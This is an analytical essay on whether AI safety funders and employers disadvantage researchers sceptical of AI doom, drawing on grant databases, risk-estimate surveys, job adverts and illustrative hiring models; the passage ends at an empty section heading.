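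Surveys of AI researchers can't show what share of grant applicants doubt AI doom. Researchers choose whether to apply, so doubters may be a much smaller share of applicants than of researchers. If a survey found that a fifth of researchers were doubters, a critic might expect a fifth of the grants to go to them. This assumes that doubters and worried researchers apply equally often, which is part of what people disagree about.

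### Deciding who counts as a doubter

The example also assumed that somebody could correctly label all 100 recipients. Whoever sorts the grants would have to decide whose views represent each organisation. Epoch's director, Sevilla, considered the risk serious, so somebody using the director's view wouldn't count Epoch as a group of doubters. They might count it if they instead used the views of its best-known writers before April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Epoch received about 70% of the money that Coefficient gave to Epoch, AI Impacts and FRI, so the share going to "doubters" across these three groups could be very small or more than two-thirds, depending on how Epoch was labelled.

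The date of a researcher's statements also matters. Sevilla said he had become more sceptical over about two years, so a coder who used his most recent statements to label Epoch's first grant, from 2022, might assign him an opinion he didn't hold then. The best date to use is probably when the grantmaker made the decision, but most researchers have never published a p(doom), and even fewer have published one close to that date.

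A single label also mixes up different kinds of doubt. Barnett's estimate of the risk was apparently close to the median, so a coder who counted only people below 5% would probably miss him, despite his other doubts. Katja Grace has criticised the usual case for AI doom but also argued for slowing AI down, so a coder could reasonably label her grants either way. Separate labels for risk, timing, alignment and the value of faster progress would be more accurate, but they would divide an already small number of doubters into even smaller groups.

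A grantmaker can't hold a researcher's opinion against them without knowing about it. If a coder labels a researcher's views based on an old blog post that the grantmaker never read, the label may be correct but irrelevant to the grant decision.

Silence is probably the most serious problem, because it could bias the count in one direction. A coder who finds no public statement of doubt will probably not count the recipient as a doubter. But some doubters may keep quiet because they fear losing money, and a study of fairness most needs to find those people. In the table's example, 100 doubters applied, and the funder appeared to approve five of them and 95 other applicants. If five of those 95 were among the 100 doubters but had never expressed doubt in public, the funder approved ten of 100 doubters and 90 of 900 others. Both rates are 10%, so five wrong labels would have made equal treatment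 look like a disadvantage for doubters.

### Counting research topics instead

Topics are much easier to label than beliefs, and people have published a few counts of grants by topic. In October 2024, 22tom spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's AI grants for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). 22tom downloaded the list, set aside the policy grants and assigned the rest to research areas, mostly by looking at the grants' names, and acknowledges that there are definitely errors.

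By this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Grants for all other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. 22tom's main conclusion was that very few of the grants were aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe.

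A pessimist might read the fall as evidence that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in the hard part of the problem. It could also reflect the shortage of grantmakers at the time, or a single call for proposals to test AI agents, which accounted for most of the evaluation grants. Some late 2024 grants were presumably not yet in the database, though a full-year projection partly allows for that.

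The count doesn't show whether optimists or pessimists got the money. Narayanan's benchmark and Belrose's interpretability research would each be in the same category as similar work by people who expected AI to kill everyone.

22tom also left out grants that weren't filed under AI risk, including those that Open Philanthropy made to FRI through its forecasting programme. FRI's tournament produced one of the best-known pieces of evidence supporting doubters, so leaving out these grants could make Open Philanthropy look less willing to fund doubters than it was.

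Another forum user sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations by cause, using the websites of all 89 organisations. Some organisations did several kinds of work, so the estimate for AI ranged from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. A count by belief would have a much wider range, because organisations usually describe their work on their websites but hardly ever say how likely their staff think AI doom is. Nobody seems to have published such a count for any of these funders.

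### Claims that the records can test

The databases are most useful for refuting claims that something never happens, because one well-documented grant is enough to do so, however many others are missing from the record. Open Philanthropy funded Belrose, Aaronson, Narayanan and Hanson, so it is false that no doubter ever gets a grant. Worried donors have also paid MIRI, so it is false that they won't fund pessimists. FRI's grant was renewed after an unwelcome result, so its funder does not always drop grantees for producing one.

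A claim that a funder has stopped supporting somebody is harder to check. A new grant would disprove it, but the lack of one could mean that the funder refused, nobody applied, the entry is late, or the money went through another organisation. Open Philanthropy's lack of listed grants to MIRI after 2020 is one example.

People can also use the records to check claims about amounts, as long as they agree on how to label the grants. Someone who thinks Coefficient spends more on measuring AI than on making it safe can sort the grants and publish the spreadsheet, as 22tom did, and anyone who disagrees can reclassify a grant. Someone could do the same for research that directly challenges the case for AI doom, since that label depends on what the grant was for, not on what the recipient privately believed.

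Public grant databases can't show whether doubters are less likely to get a grant than other equally good applicants, or whether a particular refusal had anything to do with the applicant's views. A Coefficient employee who says that few doubters apply may well be right, but outsiders would need to see the applications to check.

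## How widely do employed safety researchers' risk estimates differ?

Grant databases don't show what applicants think about AI doom, but several surveys have asked people who work on AI safety to estimate the risk. Their answers range from about 2% to 98%. Most of the disagreement is in the middle and upper part of that range, and few people gave low estimates. In the newest survey, nobody put the risk below 5%.

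### What three surveys found

The oldest of the three dates from August 2020. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. The survey defined an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of most of its potential. It counted a catastrophe as due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently, so a nuclear war that wouldn't have happened without AI would count.

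The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%, according to one of the organisers. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

Researchers who gave the same risk estimate could still be worried about different things. The survey's respondents estimated how likely each of five scenarios was, supposing that AI had caused a catastrophe. The scenarios included a single hostile system taking over the world and AI making a war between humans much worse. The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Few were confident in their answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

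*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a shorter survey from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent it to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and a research centre in Berkeley. About 117 people received it and 44 replied.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems hadn't done what the people using them intended. For the first question, he suggested comparing our future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on the problem for 200 years before anyone built AGI. The median answer was 20% for too little research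 and 30% for AI not doing what people intended, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

One respondent put the risk at about 2%, both from too little research and from AI not doing what people intended. Another gave 98% and 96%. A third gave 20% and 90%, because they thought research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. So a low answer to the research question doesn't by itself show that a respondent doubts AI doom.

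Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58%) did. Among those who did technical work, 10 of 15 did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his prediction.

The answers also varied a lot by employer. Five MIRI employees averaged 80% for AI not doing what people intended, while OpenAI respondents averaged about 21%. The four Open Philanthropy employees whose estimates ran from 6% to 50% presumably took part in this survey too. These groups are tiny, but a few more replies from MIRI or OpenAI could have noticeably changed the overall figures.

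The newest survey was taken in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The organisers asked guests for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 guests who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all the answers fell between 5% and 95%. Nine guests said 70% or more.

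| Survey | Outcome | By when | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | Any time | 75 of 135 | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Much worse future because of too little technical safety research | Any time | 44 of about 117 | 20% | About 30% |
| May 2021 | Much worse future because AI doesn't do what its users intend | Any time | The same 44 | 30% | About 40% |
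| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 published | 25% | 34% |

The Summit's guests gave high risk estimates but disagreed about how to spend money. On average, they slightly favored spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. The guests as a whole were much keener to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A researcher can therefore be as worried as a funder and still want the funder to pay for different work.

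### Why the medians don't show a trend

These medians don't show that safety researchers have become more worried since 2020, because the surveys had different respondents and different questions.

Bensinger's question about AI not doing what people intended is narrower in one respect than Clarke and colleagues' question, because it leaves out deliberate misuse. That should make the estimates lower, but the median in Bensinger's survey, nine months later, was three times as high. This may be partly because different people replied. Of those who named an employer, five out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one out of 43 in the earlier survey.

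The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Clarke and colleagues had respondents choose from a list of probabilities starting at 0.0001%, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers look normal. In his own survey, respondents could write any number, but he acknowledged that they knew he was worried about AI risk and that this might have pushed their answers up.

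His wording also left it unclear whether to count a wonderful future that was still drastically worse than the best possible one. One respondent who gave 20% for both questions had tried to compromise between the two readings. Another gave 50% for AI not doing what people intended, but said it would be more like 15% on the narrowest plausible reading. That difference of about 35 points is larger than the gap between the two surveys' medians.

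The Summit's question didn't mention AI, so guests could count pandemics and nuclear war in their estimates. They also had to decide what "disempowerment" meant. One guest put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

A researcher's risk estimate can also depend heavily on which outcome a survey asks about. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thought a takeover had about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, so Shlegeris could look like a pessimist in a survey about takeover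 and fairly moderate in one about extinction.

### Who was at the Summit?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI risk, objected that the guests largely shared an outlook, partly because the organisers had selected for it. He guessed that this outlook represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. In his view, the organisers told them to read memos by its most prominent proponents, polled the guests, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

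The organiser accepted that the guests shared an outlook, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk. But the organiser doubted that the memos had much influence, since many guests had probably answered the survey before reading them. Guests' votes also soon replaced the organisers' choices of which memos to highlight. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's timing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the guest list.

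Another commenter named five groups whose views differed from the Summit's usual outlook, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Underrepresenting some of these groups could have narrowed the range of estimates at both ends, since more guests from MIRI would probably have added very high estimates and more academics might have added low ones.

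titotal, the doubter who had complained of social pressure, thought self-selection mattered too, since people who expect AGI late are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Even a perfectly fair guest list drawn from the field's leaders would therefore leave out many doubters.

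### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers outside the safety field since 2016. It contacts those who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in a major journal. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. In one version of the main question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

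AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave estimates of at least 10%, and 26% gave estimates of at least 25%. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses.

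AI Impacts hardly changes its questions between surveys, so its results are better evidence of growing worry than the three safety surveys are. But the median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes half. That share was only 51% in the latest survey, so a small shift in opinion could have doubled the median. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

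People also quote the result loosely. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the 10% median as the chance that AI "kills us all". The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so some researchers who answered 10% may think extinction is much less likely.

The most common criticism of these surveys is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. A reader of AI Impacts' 2023 results suspected that people who weren't concerned about AI had never opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and that group would include nearly all the safety researchers who responded. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought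 had the same median risk estimate as everyone else, 5%. Safety researchers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though nobody can know what the 85% who didn't reply in 2023 would have said.

Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, also considers whether they might be biased to please funders. She says money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to paying respondents, which gets a wider range of researchers to reply. This is a good defence of how she runs the surveys, but the money may be easy to find partly because the results support the funders' worries, in which case the funders would have no need to influence her.

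Other surveys suggest AI researchers can take the risk seriously without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is presumably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. The 3% is compatible with a median of 10%, since someone who gives AI doom a 10% chance may still worry more about deepfakes or surveillance.

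Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared safety researchers with other AI experts in one survey. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but weren't asked for probabilities.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
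| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap on whether people overstate catastrophic risks is very large for a five-point scale, but the table is better evidence about academics than about safety researchers. Judging by Field's percentages, only about eight respondents were safety researchers, and all of that group's averages are consistent with seven people. Their average of 1.57 could come from six people who strongly disagreed that the risks were overstated and one who strongly agreed. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which paid for the study.

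A newer survey from October 2026, run by the news outlet Cybernews, had 103 respondents who had published or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, but its result is close to AI Impacts' 51%.

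### Where the two groups overlap

The median estimate at the Summit was 25%, and about a quarter of AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave an estimate at least that high. So many people who don't work on AI safety are about as worried as that field's leaders. The comparison is rough because the Summit's question covered disasters from any cause, but only up to 2100.

The two groups differ most at the low end. Almost half of the AI researchers gave less than 10%, while about three-quarters of the Summit's guests gave 14% or more. Some answers in the 2022 forecasting tournament were much lower. About 5% of its specialists and superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction at one in a million or less, not counting the seven people who said zero.

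Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 59 answers from the Summit was below 5%. The probability of getting no answers that low would be only about 0.2% if a tenth of the people who could have been in the sample held such a view, and about 5% if a twentieth did. So people with estimates this low could make up a few percent of the Summit's community, but probably not much more, unless they were less willing to attend or to let the organisers publish their answers.

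The question's wording may also have hidden some doubters, since a guest who put AI doom at 1% and all other disasters at 4% would have answered 5%. The 2020 survey could include more doubters, because at least half of its respondents gave 10% or less, and some of those may have been well below 5%. The evidence that doubters are scarce is therefore stronger for the field's leaders than for everyone else who works in it.

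People interested in AI doom can give very different risk estimates from AI researchers, even if they don't work on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. The question was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap is probably because these people chose to attend an event on the subject.

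### People the surveys miss

AI companies employ many safety researchers, but these surveys provide little information about them. Nobody who answered Bensinger's survey gave DeepMind as their employer. AI Impacts thinks its own survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds its respondents.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary shortened his time span to "this decade", which would end several years earlier. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10%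 chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". Both gave estimates only for extinction, so their estimates for AI doom as a whole may be higher.

Scott Aaronson gave a much lower estimate, 2%, while he was at OpenAI. These three researchers chose to publish their estimates, so their numbers don't show which view is more common among their colleagues. A researcher who thinks the danger is small has less reason to post a warning about it.

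The newest poll of alignment researchers covers more specific disagreements. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited forum users to agree or disagree with statements that a panel of 14 researchers had already considered. One statement was that most current evidence of misalignment comes from AI models playing a role. People who agree may have a much lower p(doom) than people who don't, partly for that reason. But the poll didn't collect p(doom) estimates, and Vasco Grilo, who puts the risk of extinction very low, found the statements too vague to answer. He said his response to some could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

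Other researchers object to giving a probability at all. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of AI doom before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said people knew far too little to make an estimate. A median leaves out everyone who refuses to give a number, including any doubters who think the case for doom is too weak to justify one.

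## Do employers screen for belief in AI risk?

Few of the field's leaders seem to put the risk of AI doom below 5%. One possible reason is that employers turn away people who do. In job adverts, the easiest evidence to check, most safety employers ask applicants to care about their mission, and a few come close to asking for a belief about how large the danger is.

People can care about the mission without believing that the risk is high. A 1% chance of human extinction, for example, would mean 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. One forum user who thinks the risk is low wrote that even a very low risk, around one in a thousand, would be very bad. By contrast, Matthew Barnett, the former Epoch researcher, seems to have estimates close to the median but would accept more risk for faster progress. An employer who tested applicants' p(doom) might reject the forum user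 and accept Barnett, while one who tested their commitment to reducing the risk might do the opposite.

### What employers put in writing

The eight employers in the table below do quite different work. ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, and its *Policy Advisor* advert is for people to brief members of Congress. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* advert is for someone to study the technical side of AI regulation. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, does technical research inside an AI company. MATS is a training programme that matches new researchers with experienced mentors.

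GovAI researches AI policy, and its row in the table comes from its 2026 call for research fellows. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how society could handle very rapid AI progress, and its row comes from its hiring page, *Careers*. The other two rows come from Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* and Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, an advert for grantmakers that closed in November 2025.

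| Employer | What it asks for | Could someone who puts doom at 1% honestly agree? |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A belief that "preventing the risk of extinction from superintelligence" is among the best uses of your time | Possibly |
| MIRI | People "broadly aligned with MIRI's values and willing to work toward MIRI's goals" | Only if they also want the world to be able to switch AI off |
| Google DeepMind | People "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and that it brings "potentially existential risks" | Yes, if they think AGI could be near |
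| MATS | People "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" | Yes |
| GovAI | "a strong commitment to positively shaping the lasting impacts of AI" | Yes |
| Forethought | Research "focused on helping navigate the transition to a post-superintelligence society" | Yes, if they take superintelligence seriously |
| Coefficient Giving | "well thought out views on the sources and severity of catastrophic risk" | Yes |
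| Epoch AI | Curiosity, forecasting skills and "familiarity with AI trends" | Yes |

None of the eight employers sets a minimum p(doom). ControlAI comes closest to requiring a belief, but the job consists of telling politicians that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have to mislead them, so ControlAI could reasonably refuse to hire that person. It is flexible about most other things. It doesn't require technical or AI safety experience, and it particularly values people who are credible with Republicans.

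MIRI asks for people willing to work towards its goals, which it sums up as the world needing to build an "Off Switch for AI". Someone who doubts AI doom but wants an off switch as insurance might qualify. MIRI also wants people who aren't afraid to point out flaws in their colleagues' thinking.

Google DeepMind wants staff who already agree that AGI might come soon, which is disputed, even though its team says it prefers producing knowledge to campaigning and sees its main role as helping to settle factual disagreements. The words "might" and "potentially" make this a mild test. Scott Aaronson, who put the risk at 2%, could presumably have passed it, but Vasco Grilo, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at one in a million, probably couldn't do so honestly. Google DeepMind adds that its team isn't unanimous and disagrees a lot about the details and the best plan, but applicants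 mostly have to accept premises that many doubters reject before they can join that debate.

MATS doesn't want people who are only after "a general career in AI", and expects applicants to know the main arguments about AI risk already. It accepts about 4–7% of applicants, so a slight preference for the more worried of two good candidates could decide many cases. But in its call for autumn 2026, MATS described the candidates it wanted by their skills and backgrounds, and welcomed researchers who had never worked on machine learning. Part of the application is specific to each research stream, so a doubter's views may matter more to some mentors than to others. Screening for belief at MATS would also affect other employers, because 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security.

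### Requirements that don't mention belief

Coefficient wants its technical grantmakers to have views on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify which views. It also wants them to understand the cases for and against different lines of research, and to change their minds regularly through conversation. A doubter could do all this well. But the most junior hires have typically spent much of their time, for between six months and two years, thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety. People who think the danger is tiny are less likely to have done that, so an employer can end up with few doubters without asking about beliefs.

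Coefficient Giving asks for less in some of its other jobs. *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* lists familiarity with the issues around transformative AI as preferred but not required, although the person hired would fund projects to build support for addressing those issues. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* asks candidates whose main strength is technical for "independent judgment" about AI's capabilities and risks. For a team that plans for AGI arriving soon, Coefficient Giving wanted somebody with more "context on AI futurism", which means knowledge of the subject. Someone who expects AGI to arrive later could still be good at that planning.

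Employers also differ in how much they learn about an applicant's motives. Google DeepMind asks applicants for a paragraph on why they want to work there, and somebody on the team reads it. Google DeepMind says the paragraph is especially important for people who haven't worked on extreme risks from AI, because their commitment is hard to judge from a CV. Epoch tells applicants not to send a cover letter, so whoever first reads an application may not know how worried the applicant is about AI risk. Epoch was still recruiting this way in 2026, after the Mechanize dispute.

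Job adverts show only the criteria that employers are willing to put in writing. Google DeepMind uses a short screening interview to quiz candidates on "a few things that matter to us", but doesn't tell them beforehand what those things are. Coefficient gives candidates who advance a paid test that takes six to eight hours. Its advert doesn't show whether arguing that the danger from AI is small would count against a candidate.

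### An argument about hiring doubters

Forethought tells applicants that it has no house views and is happy for staff to publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with. In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, Lizka, a researcher there, encouraged people to consider applying.

One reader mostly agreed with Lizka but thought it would be frustrating and unproductive for Forethought to hire Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, or anyone else whose basic assumptions differed as much. The reader thought it might be great to have such people visit for a week or so to find out exactly where they disagreed.

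Lizka didn't remember the exact position, but thought that projects based on a strong belief that AI won't change the world much were out of scope for Forethought. However, someone who thought this belief was probably right could still fit in by treating their work as a bet on AI being transformative. Lizka also wanted Forethought to be able to conclude that AI wasn't a big deal, if that was true, and change its mission.

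Someone else disagreed that people who expect AI to change little were out of scope. Such people might work on the governance of outer space, or write up why they hold that view and answer the objections. This person also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world more than a little. Another participant's shortlist of people they would be very excited about included someone who didn't believe at all that AI would cause explosive growth.

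Lizka's idea of a bet is useful because it separates belief from willingness to do the job, just as a fire inspector doesn't have to think that a particular building will burn down. But the idea works less well for someone who researches whether the danger exists, since they would be betting on a possibility they have spent years arguing against.

### The case for screening

Safety researchers often have to choose their own problems, and a manager can't check every choice. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger might choose questions that are easier to publish on but do little to reduce it. Google DeepMind says its team gets a lot done because its members are "on the same page" and can coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to. This is the team's own account, but it is plausible, because a group that has to debate whether AGI is possible before every project will finish fewer projects.

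Training programmes also have to consider what their fellows will do next. MATS gives each fellow $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or roughly $30,000 over ten weeks, not counting housing, meals and travel. If a fellow then goes to work on making AI more capable, donors may have paid to increase the risk they wanted to reduce. Employers have a similar worry about staff leaving for organisations with opposing aims, which Epoch's critics raised after some of its staff left to start Mechanize.

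Some employees also see sensitive information, such as Google DeepMind's safety team, which can use the company's most advanced models and learn how the company made them. Employers have good reason to want trustworthy people in these jobs, but p(doom) is a poor way to find them. An optimist might use the information to start a rival company, and a pessimist who thought the employer was about to kill everyone might feel obliged to leak it. The employer would learn more from references and from how the applicant had handled confidential work before.

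These arguments mostly support testing for commitment and good conduct. They support testing for a high estimate of AI risk only if an employer can't measure commitment directly and thinks worried people are more likely to be committed. That may often be the case, but such a test also rejects committed doubters.

### The case against screening

People who share a mistake are unlikely to notice it. Suppose six colleagues review a plan that rests on a bad assumption, and each has a 30% chance of spotting it. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 88%. If they all reason in the same way, the chance is closer to 30%, which is little better than having one reviewer.

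A shared outlook can delay useful research. Google DeepMind's team, for example, concentrates on much more capable future systems, and it tells applicants this partly to attract people who are enthusiastic about the approach. The team admits that this focus has probably made it late to pursue some valuable research on present systems. A colleague who thought the team worried too much about the future might have pushed for that research earlier, though the others might not have listened.

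*We are incredibly homogenous* makes a broader version of this argument about effective altruism. It claims that diversity is one of the main predictors of how intelligently a group acts, and that the movement's institutions seem to select against it. This diversity includes differences in training, politics, temperament and life experience. An employer could therefore hire people whose p(doom) ranges from 1% to 99% and still have staff who think alike in other ways. Lizka wanted colleagues who would notice hidden assumptions, and thought that even the usual ways of talking about "alignment" or "an AI" might contain some.

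Conformity can also grow from one hiring round to the next. GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists helping to assess candidates for future research posts among a fellow's duties. This is normal and sensible, since researchers are good judges of research. But if each generation of staff slightly prefers people who reason as they do, the staff could become more alike without anyone intending it.

Applicants can also misstate their views, especially when the employer has published the views it wants them to hold. Suppose 100 doubters apply to an employer that rejects anyone who admits to a low p(doom), and 40 of them hide their estimates. The employer rejects the 60 honest ones and chooses among the 40 who were willing to mislead it. Those it hires disagree with it but have learned not to say so, which is probably the worst result for an employer that wants both trust and good criticism.

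### How a staff comes to have few doubters

An employer can end up with staff who mostly worry about AI risk because worried people are more likely to seek jobs there, the employer screens for that belief, employees become worried after joining, or people who disagree leave. Several of these can happen at once.

People decide whether to apply before employers can screen them, and employers can encourage this self-selection without rejecting anyone. ControlAI's *Exceptional Talent, Global* recommends that people read two long documents, *The Compendium* and *A Narrow Path*, to judge whether they would be a good fit. A doubter may read them and decide not to apply. People may also rule themselves out by mistake. William MacAskill, commenting on Lizka's post, worried that people would see Forethought as "the Will MacAskill org" and assume they had to share his outlook. Another person there encouraged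 readers to apply even if they felt they didn't belong among effective altruists or AI safety people.

Employers can filter out doubters who apply, either deliberately, such as with a question about AI risk, or accidentally, such as by asking for experience that few doubters have.

People may change their minds after joining because they see better evidence, or because disagreeing with their colleagues is uncomfortable. An employer could hire 20 people with low estimates of AI risk and find two years later that none of them still hold those estimates, even though nobody left. People can also become more doubtful after joining.

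Finally, doubters may leave sooner. Suppose an organisation starts with 20 doubters and 40 worried employees, and hires nobody else. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the worried employees leave each year, about seven doubters and 29 worried employees remain after three years. The doubters' share falls from a third to about a fifth, even if the organisation treated every applicant equally.

There are examples of several of these, but they are anecdotes and can't show how common each is. Aaronson was open about his doubts while he worked on safety at OpenAI. Jaime Sevilla became more sceptical while running Epoch. Barnett left Epoch and helped start Mechanize, and nothing suggests that Epoch pushed him out.

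First-hand accounts from doubters who lost a job offer over their views would be more useful, but none seems to be public. The lack of accounts is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Coefficient, for example, told candidates for its technical jobs that it couldn't give feedback in the early stages, even on the work test.

### Two worlds with the same staff

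A made-up example shows why you can't tell from a list of current staff which process produced it. In the example, 2,000 people could work in AI safety, of whom 1,000 have low estimates of the risk, 600 middling and 400 high. The applicants are equally good, and nobody changes their mind or leaves after joining.

In the first world, worried people are much more likely to apply, but employers hire a quarter of the applicants from every group.

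| Risk estimate | Potential recruits | Share who apply | Applicants | Share hired | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Middling | 600 | 10% | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| High | 400 | 40% | 160 | 25% | 40 |

In the second world, more doubters apply, but employers strongly prefer worried applicants.

| Risk estimate | Potential recruits | Share who apply | Applicants | Share hired | Staff |
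|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 6.25% | 5 |
| Middling | 600 | 10% | 60 | 25% | 15 |
| High | 400 | 20% | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Both worlds have five doubters among 60 staff. But a doubter who applies is as likely to be hired as anyone else in the first world, and only one-eighth as likely as an applicant with a high estimate in the second. The staff lists match because the share of each group that gets hired is the share who apply multiplied by the share of those applicants whom employers accept. Among people with low estimates, 2% apply in the first world and employers accept 25% of them, while 8% apply in the second and employers accept 6.25%, so 0.5% of the group is hired in both.

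As with grants, the overall success rate hardly helps, since it is 25% in the first world and about 27% in the second.

Over time, the second world could come to look more like the first. If doubters heard that employers accepted only 6.25% of the doubters who applied, fewer would apply. If their application rate fell from 8% to 2%, 20 doubters would apply, as in the first world, and employers would hire about one of them. An employer could then truthfully say that hardly any doubters apply, although its own hiring had discouraged them.

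Staff surveys give only limited evidence about whether employers screen for belief in AI risk. If an employer's staff give a wide range of risk estimates, the employer can't have been rejecting everyone below a cutoff within that range, unless some staff changed their minds after joining. In 2021, the lowest estimate from four Open Philanthropy employees was 6%, so Open Philanthropy presumably wasn't rejecting everyone below 20%. Estimates across the whole field ranged from about 2% to 98%, but that range shows less about any one employer. It could be nearly as wide even if MIRI had hired only people with high estimates and OpenAI had hired people with lower ones.

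Estimates below 5% could be scarce even if employers don't filter at all, as in the first world, or if they filter much less than in the second. If 4% of people with low estimates applied and employers hired 12.5% of those applicants, while the other two groups applied and were hired at the same rates as in the first world, there would again be five doubters, 15 people with middling estimates and 40 with high ones. Each doubter who applied would have been half as likely to be hired as an equally good applicant who was more worried.

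## What kind of study could detect a disadvantage?

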